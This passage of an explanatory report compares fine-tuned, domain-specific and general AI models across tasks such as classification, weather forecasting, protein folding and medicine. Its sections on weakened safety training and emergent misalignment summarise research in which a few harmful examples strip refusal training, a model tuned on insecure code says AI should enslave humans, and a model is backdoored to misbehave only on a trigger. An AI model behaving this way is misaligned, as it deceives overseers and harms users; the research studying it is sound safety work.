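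But one good year is weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI's improvement has already stopped with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limit of its assessment, that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A developer could therefore see its models misbehave less over several generations and still be wrong to expect the same of the next.

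## What can targeted fine-tuning do, and where does it fail?

Fine-tuning can make a small model match or beat a much larger one at a narrow, well-defined task, often with only a few hundred examples. The small model still lacks the larger one's breadth, and fine-tuning can unintentionally damage its other skills and its safety training.

### From examples to new behaviour

In supervised fine-tuning, developers prepare examples of the output they want, such as questions with good answers or emails with the right label. Training works much as it does in pre-training, except that the model learns to predict the tokens of the example answers. Because the parameters already encode grammar and many facts, a small dataset can change the model's behaviour a lot. To make a classifier, developers often add a small final layer that gives a probability for each label.

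This requires someone to write down a good answer, which is hard for open-ended requests. Most people find it easier to say which of two poems is better than to write a good one, and training on human preferences makes use of this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
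2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model.
3. The model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For each pair of answers in the second step, the reward model's loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

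where $r_w$ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If one answer scores a point higher, the reward model gives it a 73% chance of being the preferred one, and a lead of three points means 95%. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so many of these judgments were close.

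The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. OpenAI found, for example, that one of its reward models favoured answers that mentioned goblins. To limit the effect of such errors, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward in the third step when the model's answers drifted too far from those of the model produced in the first step.

### Training less than 1% of the parameters

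Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each new task produces another model as big as the original. A hundred versions of GPT-3 at 350 gigabytes each would fill 35 terabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large grids of parameters, called weight matrices. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

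$$W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. The width of $B$, which equals the height of $A$, is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the count is:

| | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ (frozen) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| $B$ (trained) | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| $A$ (trained) | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Total trained | | 131,072, or 0.78% of $W$ |

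$B$ starts as all zeros, so when training begins, the model behaves exactly like the original. After training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W$ once, so the adapted model runs just as fast.

Training fewer parameters makes LoRA less flexible, because $BA$ can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 4,096. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs few directions, and their results support this. On a standard set of language tasks, the model RoBERTa-large averaged 88.9 when all 355 million parameters were fine-tuned and 89.0 when LoRA trained 0.8 million. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough. LoRA also cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each adapter took up only 35 megabytes, so storing a hundred of them with the base model would take about 354 gigabytes.

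LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to adapt a model, but not those needed to run it. An adapted GPT-3 still uses all 175 billion parameters to answer each question. To reduce computation at inference, a developer has to fine-tune a smaller model, which may not be good enough.

### Two early results

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tested how little data it takes to change a model's behaviour. They wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on sensitive topics, for example that beauty is subjective. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 80 questions they had prepared with answers of 40 to 340 words. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

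Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer found that the models trained on the 80 texts came closer to the chosen positions. Those models were also less toxic, according to software that scores how offensive a text is. The control models, trained on good writing unrelated to the chosen values, came in between on toxicity, so good writing alone helped a little. Scores on most ability tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close equivalent in the training set, so the models were not just repeating their training texts.

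The effect was strongest in the largest models. The largest untuned model had the highest toxicity score, and the largest tuned model had the lowest. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that fine-tuning drew on similar text the models had already seen in pre-training. If so, larger models respond better because they have absorbed more of that text, and fine-tuning works best when combined with scale. Fine-tuning would then also struggle to bring out values that are rare in the pre-training data, and Solaiman and Dennison warn that their method may not work well for under-represented cultures.

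Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning improved responses to its customers' requests more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, and that spending more on fine-tuning was better value than training larger models.

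That conclusion compares a tuned small model with an untuned large one, but a company that can afford the large model can tune it too. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3, raters preferred the tuned version to the original 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original's prompt included worked examples. The small model also had a weakness that didn't show up in the preference ratings. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size, while tuning improved the larger ones.

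InstructGPT also showed how much the choice of data matters. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks, but raters slightly preferred the model fine-tuned on only the 13,000 prompts with contractors' answers. The public collections contained a lot of classification and question answering, but these tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Most customers wanted the model to write something or come up with ideas.

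### Small tuned models against large prompted ones

Most comparisons of small tuned models with large prompted ones concern classification, which accounted for only 3.5% of the requests OpenAI sampled in 2022. The small models do very well at classification. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compares fine-tuned models of 125 million to 435 million parameters with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four political science tasks. The large models were given a description of each task but no examples. By Erdil's estimate, GPT-4 had about 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest of the small models.

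| Accuracy | Best tuned model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative economic news | 92% | 87% | 86% | 73% |
| Tweets for or against a Supreme Court nominee | 94% | 58% | 61% | 50% |
| Anger in German political texts | 89% | 20% | 15% | 71% |
| Nationalist parties' opposition to the EU (three grades) | 92% | 38% | 26% | 83% |

The small models needed only about 200 to 500 labelled examples to get most of the benefit. The result for anger looks suspicious, because Claude was right only 15% of the time when random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time. Bucher and Martini attribute the low scores to the subtlety of the task, but a mistake in the prompt or in how they recorded the answers seems at least as likely. Fine-tuning still did better on the other three tasks.

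Four more recent studies used newer commercial models. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) sorted texts about political conflict, and *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) used two datasets of documents. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tested whether a model can tell that a search query is ambiguous. Finally, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tried to pick out Reddit posts from a forum about anxiety. The decimals in this table are F1 scores, which combine how many of the right cases a model finds with how many of its finds are right:

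| | Small tuned model | Best prompted commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Political conflict | 79.7% (110 million parameters) | 65.9% (Gemini Flash) |
| Two sets of documents | 0.860 and 0.785 (3 billion) | 0.823 and 0.752 (Claude Opus 4.6, given five examples) |
| Ambiguous queries | 96.6% (3 billion) | 79.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Anxiety posts | 0.831 (110 million) | 0.846 (a frontier model, given no examples) |

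On ambiguous queries, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-4o because it called too many clear queries ambiguous. The small model scored only 64.8% before fine-tuning, so its lead comes from fine-tuning. Larger fine-tuned models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. A tuned model with 20 billion parameters did worse on these queries than the one with 3 billion, and on political conflict a tuned model with 8 billion scored 72.9%, below the one with 110 million.

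These studies may understate what large models can do. Gemini Flash is not Google's largest model, and *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* predicts that better prompts would improve the commercial models' results. But it points out that a researcher who spends weeks perfecting a prompt might as well fine-tune a model.

The anxiety study shows that high scores can be misleading. In its data, 69.3% of the posts labelled as anxiety contained the word "anxiety" or a variant, so a model could do well by looking for the word. When Huynh and Pham deleted these words, the score of a tuned model with 3 billion parameters fell by 25.4 points, more than any other model's, while a prompted frontier model's score fell by only 8.6. A screening tool is most useful for people who haven't yet realised that they have anxiety, and they are less likely to use the word, so the shortcut learned in fine-tuning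 fails for them.

### What the labels add

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every permitted answer, on 46 test sets from 24 published papers. Given only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on all 8 test sets where that method had not learned from the paper's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had.

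Šuppa and Kopčan attribute most of Jev's shortfalls to annotation rules that aren't evident from the label's name. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which GPT-5 added its own names to a fixed list of 51 subcategories. Frontier models trailed the tuned model by 15 to 20 points on the study's main test but by only 7.4 on outside data, so much of the tuned model's advantage came from having learned the list.

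If a missing rule were the whole problem, writing it into the prompt would solve it. Šuppa and Kopčan tried this, and it raised scores by 2.5 points on average. Then they used 500 labelled examples, plus several hundred more to choose between versions, in different ways. They measured how much of the gap between the prompted model and the published method each way closed:

| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed |
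|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% |
| Adjusting them and searching for better questions to ask Jev | 72% |
| Fine-tuning a model with a few hundred million parameters | 59% |
| LoRA on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters | 97% |

Searching for better questions cost about $1.66 per task and did about as well as fine-tuning a small model, without changing any of Jev's parameters. So some of the benefit people credit to fine-tuning comes from having labelled examples. The best result came from fine-tuning a model more than 60 times as large as the small ones, which fits the PALMS finding that fine-tuning and size work well together. Fine-tuning with LoRA took about one hour on a single H100 chip.

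The exact shares might differ for other tasks, since Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the 24 papers because they expected them to be hard. Jev is also not one of the largest frontier models, so a stronger model might have matched more of the published methods from a prompt alone.

### Lost skills and weakened safety training

The same parameters serve many tasks, so a change that improves one output can make others worse. The fine-tuning loss covers only the chosen examples, so it doesn't penalise damage elsewhere. After OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models on human preferences, they did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French to English. OpenAI calls this an alignment tax, and reduced it by mixing some of the original pre-training text into the last stage of training. The tuned model then overtook GPT-3 on one test, but still did worse on translation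 and two reading tests.

Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests of almost any kind. Ordinary datasets of instructions and helpful answers had a weaker effect, raising the share of harmful responses from about 5% to over 30%. One likely reason is that every request in such a dataset gets a helpful answer, so the training never rewards a refusal. Adding examples of good refusals reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

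GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be more robust. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model can't rely on the developer's earlier safety tests. It has to repeat them, which adds to the cost of an otherwise cheap method.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a stranger failure in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original GPT-4o almost never did, and about 6% of the time on a broader set.

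The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions and applied it far beyond programming. PALMS may have worked in a similar way, with 80 answers changing how a model responded to questions unlike any of them. Fine-tuning can work with few examples because models generalise from them, but this also means that bad examples can affect behaviour on unrelated tasks.

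In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters. Earlier results had been strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, which suggested that the effect might require a capable model. The researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers at rates of up to 40%. A single rank-one LoRA adapter could cause the effect. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix above, such an adapter has 8,192 parameters.

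Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to train a model on narrow data without making it broadly misaligned. They varied how fast the model learned over the course of training, but no run that learned the narrow task equally well was clearly better aligned overall. The misalignment varied a lot between questions, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer might use this to decide which questions to test most carefully.

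Misalignment caused by fine-tuning looks easier to repair than to prevent. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples brought a misaligned model back to normal. It also identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied the misbehaviour, which developers could monitor. However, someone has to notice the problem first. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so ordinary tests would miss the problem.

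Few companies would deliberately fine-tune a model on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code, but a company might easily train one on years of its own code or customer emails without checking them. Nobody knows how many bad examples in that data would be too many. Careful screening is practical for 500 examples but much harder for 500,000.

### When fine-tuning replaces a larger model

A fine-tuned small model can replace a large one when the task has a fixed set of answers, experts can label several hundred typical cases, and the categories rarely change. A political scientist sorting a million news reports could use one. So could a hospital that must not send patient records to an outside company, provided it tests the model on cases without the obvious keywords.

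For open-ended work, fine-tuning depends on what the model learned in pre-training. An assistant that can write in many styles and answer unexpected questions needs a base model that already has those abilities, and fine-tuning mostly determines how the model uses them. A small tuned model may also rely on a large one for its training data, as in distillation.

Many tasks fall in between, and a buyer can't tell from their descriptions which approach will work. Šuppa and Kopčan could not predict which labels a prompted model would apply correctly, so they recommend trying a prompt first, which cost them about $0.05 per 1,000 items. A buyer needs a few hundred labelled cases to judge the result. If the prompt doesn't work well enough, the same person can label 500 more and fine-tune a model.

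## When do domain-specific models beat general ones?

Domain-specific models are most successful with data other than ordinary text, such as weather measurements and protein structures. They perform tasks that general language models can't, often with a tiny fraction of a frontier model's training compute. Language models trained on the text of one field, such as medicine or finance, have a much weaker record, because general models have usually trained on a lot of the same text.

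### Weather

For decades the best weather forecasts came from physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. More computing power makes these models more accurate, but old weather records don't directly improve them. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network on 39 years of these records.

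GraphCast starts with two snapshots of the world's weather, one from now and one from six hours ago, and predicts the next one, six hours ahead. It then uses its own predictions as input until the forecast reaches ten days. Each snapshot contains 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for about a million places, or 236 million numbers in total. Even at one token per number, a single snapshot would be over 200 times as long as a million-token prompt, which is already very long for a language model.

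GraphCast's design also suits the atmosphere. Points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast transfers the data to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. Each point exchanges information with its neighbours and, through longer connections, with distant points, so the influence of a distant storm can reach it in a few steps. The network predicts only the change from the latest snapshot, so its default forecast is that the weather will stay the same. A standard language model treats its input as a sequence of tokens and has no built-in representation of distance on a sphere.

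Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES was then the most accurate system that issued a single forecast.

| | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Physical equations | Neural network with 36.7 million parameters |
| Training | None | About four weeks on 32 chips |
| Time for a 10-day forecast | About an hour on a supercomputer | Under a minute on one chip |

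GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and forecast lead time. Most of the cases where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in its training. The comparison left out rain because the reference data for rain are unreliable.

GraphCast has fewer parameters than AlexNet had in 2012. Training it took at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the total if its chips had run at peak speed throughout. That is a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

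ECMWF put its own neural network, the AIFS, into regular service in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that training takes about three days and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one chip. In the medium range, the AIFS has a lead of 12 to 24 hours over the physics model, so its six-day forecast is about as good as the physics model's forecast for five or five and a half days. ECMWF (2025) says making a forecast this way takes about 1,000 times less energy.

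An earlier version of the AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues corrected this with a final step that replaces any negative value with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

The limit made the network's task easier, because on a dry day it could output any negative number instead of exactly zero. Rain forecasts improved by about a day of lead time, and most of the improvement disappeared when the team retrained the model without the limit. Building in the fact that rainfall cannot be negative helped a great deal here, although Sutton argues that building human knowledge into a system eventually holds it back. The AIFS still predicts too little heavy rain.

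The AIFS also still depends on the physics model. Both start from the same estimate of the current weather, which ECMWF makes by combining about 60 million observations with an earlier short-term forecast. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the physics model, which changed this estimate and made the existing AIFS less accurate. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining the AIFS with five months of data from the upgraded system helped, but errors in Arctic temperatures near the surface were still up to 30% larger than before the upgrade when measured against ECMWF's own estimates. A specialised model can therefore need retraining even when the physics of the atmosphere hasn't changed.

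### Record-breaking weather

A model that learns from past weather might fail when the weather has no precedent. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast and two other neural networks on about 249,000 local heat, cold and wind records from 2020. The physics-based model HRES was more accurate for all three types of record at almost every lead time. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their predictions had a soft cap.

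Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that this comparison is unfair. Developers trained these networks to minimise squared error, so when the outcome is uncertain, the networks predict the average of the possibilities. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 35 °C or 41 °C, and the local record is 39 °C. The best prediction by this measure is 38 °C, so the network will not predict a new record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it might predict 41 °C.

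Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw output. The better of the two AI ensembles was Google's WeatherNext 2. The last row of this table uses the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities:

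| | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, corrected | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | | 14% | 24% |

The correction removes most of the physics ensemble's complete misses, but WeatherNext 2 still gives better probabilities. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a different method to compare single forecasts fairly and found that GraphCast and FuXi, another neural network, were the most informative about extremes in most settings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines how the choice of test affects the ranking.

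Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the networks have a structural problem with unprecedented weather now looks too strong, at least for heat. Wessel and colleagues tested only one year, and they didn't test cold or wind, where the physics models may still be better. A single forecast from one of the older networks is still likely to understate extremes, whatever the reason.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021, researchers had found the shapes of around 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known sequences. Only 35% of human proteins matched an entry in the public database of structures, and many of those entries covered just a fragment, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

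AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe how they built knowledge of evolution and geometry into the network. The evolutionary knowledge comes from the sequences of many related proteins in other species, which AlphaFold receives along with the sequence it has to fold. These sequences are useful because, as *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart in the chain.

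The geometric knowledge concerns distances. AlphaFold keeps a record of the relation between every pair of amino acids and updates these records in groups of three, because the distances between any three points must satisfy

$$d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC}$$

If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The last part of the network places each amino acid in space, using calculations that give the same shape however the protein is turned. A language model would have to learn from examples that distances are limited in this way and that turning a protein doesn't change its shape.

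Jumper and colleagues entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a 2020 blind test of protein structure prediction that used unpublished structures. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so biologists know which parts to check. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, and predicting the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics chip.

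AlphaFold's success depended on decades of laboratory work that few fields can match, since it learned from protein structures researchers had already found. It also doesn't refute Sutton, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, covers more kinds of molecules with less built-in knowledge. DeepMind simplified the processing of related sequences and removed the special treatment of rotations, so the network has to learn in training that a rotated protein is the same protein. Built-in knowledge may matter most when a field is new to machine learning or short of data.

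### Tables

In Varoquaux and colleagues' health examples, the neural networks that failed to beat simpler methods, such as boosted trees, had been trained only for the task at hand. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) instead trained TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a different random rule. It learned to fill in missing entries in tables it had never seen.

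A hospital might give TabPFN a table of 300 past patients with known outcomes and one new patient whose outcome is unknown. The network predicts the outcome in a single pass without changing any of its parameters. *TabPFN* (2025), written for statisticians, explains this as an approximation to Bayesian inference:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

Here $x$ is the new patient's data, $y$ the outcome, $D$ the table of past patients and $\phi$ a rule that might have produced the table. The prediction is an average over all such rules, weighted by how well each fits the past patients. With only 300 patients, many rules fit about equally well, so averaging over them is safer than choosing one.

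Hollmann and colleagues claim that TabPFN outperforms all earlier methods "by a wide margin" on tables with up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest alternatives that had been tuned for four hours. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which applies TabPFN to materials such as explosives, adds that TabPFN predicts a range of possible values with their probabilities, which would be useful to someone handling explosives.

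However, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, from July 2026, found no overall advantage for the foundation models on medical data. Dataset size also limits where TabPFN can be used. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* used it to classify antibodies but left it out of a task with 813,878 training examples, far more than its developers recommend. Their report on the newest version, *TabPFN-3* (2026), lists successful uses in heart disease, eye disease and drug discovery, but such a list naturally leaves out failures. Tree-based methods don't always perform best on tabular data, but a hospital should still compare them with TabPFN on its own patients' data, which takes little time.

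TabPFN is specialised for tabular data but can be used in many fields. The same network can predict the strength of an explosive or a patient's risk of heart disease, so its cost can be spread over many users, as with a general language model.

### Financial text

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter language model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The financial text included news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own documents, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025).

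*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) summarises Bloomberg's comparison of BloombergGPT with other models on 5 public financial tasks, 12 internal ones and 42 general ones. BloombergGPT was far better than the other models at judging whether financial text was positive or negative. On general tasks, it was the best model of its size but did worse than Google's PaLM, which was ten times larger. This was good evidence that training on financial text helps with financial tasks and need not make a model worse at everything else.

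However, OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before the paper appeared. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, taking BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper because the model wasn't public:

| | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news (F1) | 0.51 | 0.86 |
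| Answering questions about company reports (accuracy) | 43% | 76% |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations (F1) | 0.61 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 did clearly better on the first two tasks, with no special financial training that OpenAI has disclosed. Financial training gave BloombergGPT an advantage over models closer to its own size, but GPT-4's much greater scale, along with OpenAI's later training, outweighed it. By the usual rule, BloombergGPT took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. A company in Bloomberg's position would now do better to start from a strong open-weight model than to train its own from scratch.

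### Medical text

General language models can compete with specialised ones even in medicine, where a large literature and a distinct vocabulary should favour specialisation. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned for medicine, led on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) that GPT-4 could beat it with better prompts and no medical fine-tuning.

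They called their method Medprompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes its parts:

1. For each question, a program finds similar questions from a training set and puts them in the prompt as examples.
2. The examples include step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote itself, and GPT-4 reasons in the same way about the new question.
3. GPT-4 answers the question several times with the answer options in a different order, and the most common answer wins.

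GPT-4 with Medprompt had the best results on all nine datasets in a standard medical collection. On the licensing exam questions, it scored over 90% and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model, which implies that the specialised model scored about 86%. GPT-4 still needed the exam's training questions to find good examples, so it had some help from medical data. Prompts like these also make each answer more expensive. A later paper found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did better with a simple prompt than GPT-4 did with Medprompt, so the elaborate prompting soon became unnecessary.

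Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 differ in much more than medical training. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of that training better. It compares seven medical language models and two medical models that also handle images, each with the exact general model it was built from. The only difference within a pair was the additional training on medical material, such as research papers, clinical guidelines and textbooks.

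The team also gave each model its best chance. For every model and dataset, it tried 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the best one. It then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see whether a difference could be due to chance. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models compared with their general versions as follows:

| Result for the medical model | Share of comparisons |
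|---|---|
| Significantly better | 12.1% |
| No significant difference | 49.8% |
| Significantly worse | 38.2% |

Medical training made models worse about three times as often as it made them better. Only one of the seven language models improved consistently, and it was fairly poor to begin with. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models had already learned much of the medical material in pre-training. They also found that using the same prompt for both models in a pair and ignoring differences due to chance made medical training look better than it was, which may explain why many developers had reported success.

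These were multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge more than the ability to write a good discharge letter. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) extends the study with questions about clinical notes and a comparison after further fine-tuning, and reaches a similar conclusion. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Better general models since then have probably made it even harder to gain from training on public medical text, though a developer with private records might do better.

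The medical results are consistent with the success of small fine-tuned classifiers. Those classifiers learned labelling rules that a general model couldn't know, while the medical models mostly trained on public documents that a general model could have learned from too.

### The mathematics olympiad

In mathematics, a general model overtook two specialised programs within a year. Google DeepMind entered the specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for high-school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. In 2025, DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model, with a reasoning mode called Deep Think.

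| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points out of 42 | 28 (silver medal level) | 35 (gold medal level) |
| Problem statements | Translated into formal language by people | In ordinary English |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions |

The general model scored seven points higher, though the gain alone isn't conclusive because the problems differed between the two years. It was also clearly faster and easier to use, since it kept to the time limit and read the problems in English. OpenAI reported the same score in 2025 for an experimental general model.

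However, DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other problems, and had supplied it with a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. It is therefore better described as a general model with specialised training. AlphaProof also keeps an important advantage, because a computer can verify its proofs in Lean, whereas human graders had to read Gemini's.

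### Conditions that favour specialisation

Whether a domain-specific model beats a general one seems to depend mostly on the kind of data. If a field's knowledge is mostly in public text, a general model has probably learned much of it already, and the next one will learn more. A specialized model has a better chance with data such as millions of temperature readings or the positions of atoms, because language models have trained on little of it and their design doesn't suit it. The specialized model also needs enough training data, though TabPFN shows that artificial data can sometimes replace real examples.

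The task should also stay the same for long enough to repay the cost of building the model. The break-even calculation for clinics left out running costs and rebuilding. More generally, a model that costs $F$ to build, lasts $T$ years and handles $u$ uses a year at $c_s$ each saves money when

$$u\,T\,(c_g - c_s) > F$$

where $c_g$ is the cost per use of a general model of equal quality. If the model costs $500,000 and saves one cent per use, it has to handle 50 million uses. That is 10 million a year if it lasts five years but 50 million a year if it lasts only one. A model's useful life can end because its input changes, as at ECMWF, or because a general model overtakes it, as happened to BloombergGPT almost immediately.

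Checkable output helps specialised models because developers can quickly tell which models are good and can train on the correct answers. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and CASP gave protein researchers a blind test. But developers of general models can train on correct answers too. The olympiad problems were easier to grade than most human work, yet AlphaProof didn't keep its lead over Gemini. Where answers are easy to check but the material is text, a specialised model's lead may be short.

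Privacy alone is a weak reason to choose a domain-specific model over a general one. Jeong and colleagues mention patient privacy and the price of commercial models as motives for building open medical models. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company needs a model that runs on its own computers, but a general open-weight model could do that too. Specialisation helps here only if it makes the model small enough for the hospital's hardware.

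General models increasingly call specialised ones as tools, so a user doesn't always have to choose between them. ChemCrow, a research system from 2023, connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, including one that plans how to make a molecule. GPT-4 interpreted the request and decided which tool to use, while the tools did the chemistry. A farmer could ask a chatbot in Swahili whether to plant this week, and the chatbot could look up a forecast from the AIFS and explain it. The chatbot might still choose the wrong tool or misreport the tool's output, so the whole system needs testing even if the forecast is excellent.

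## Can smaller general models do the work of the largest?

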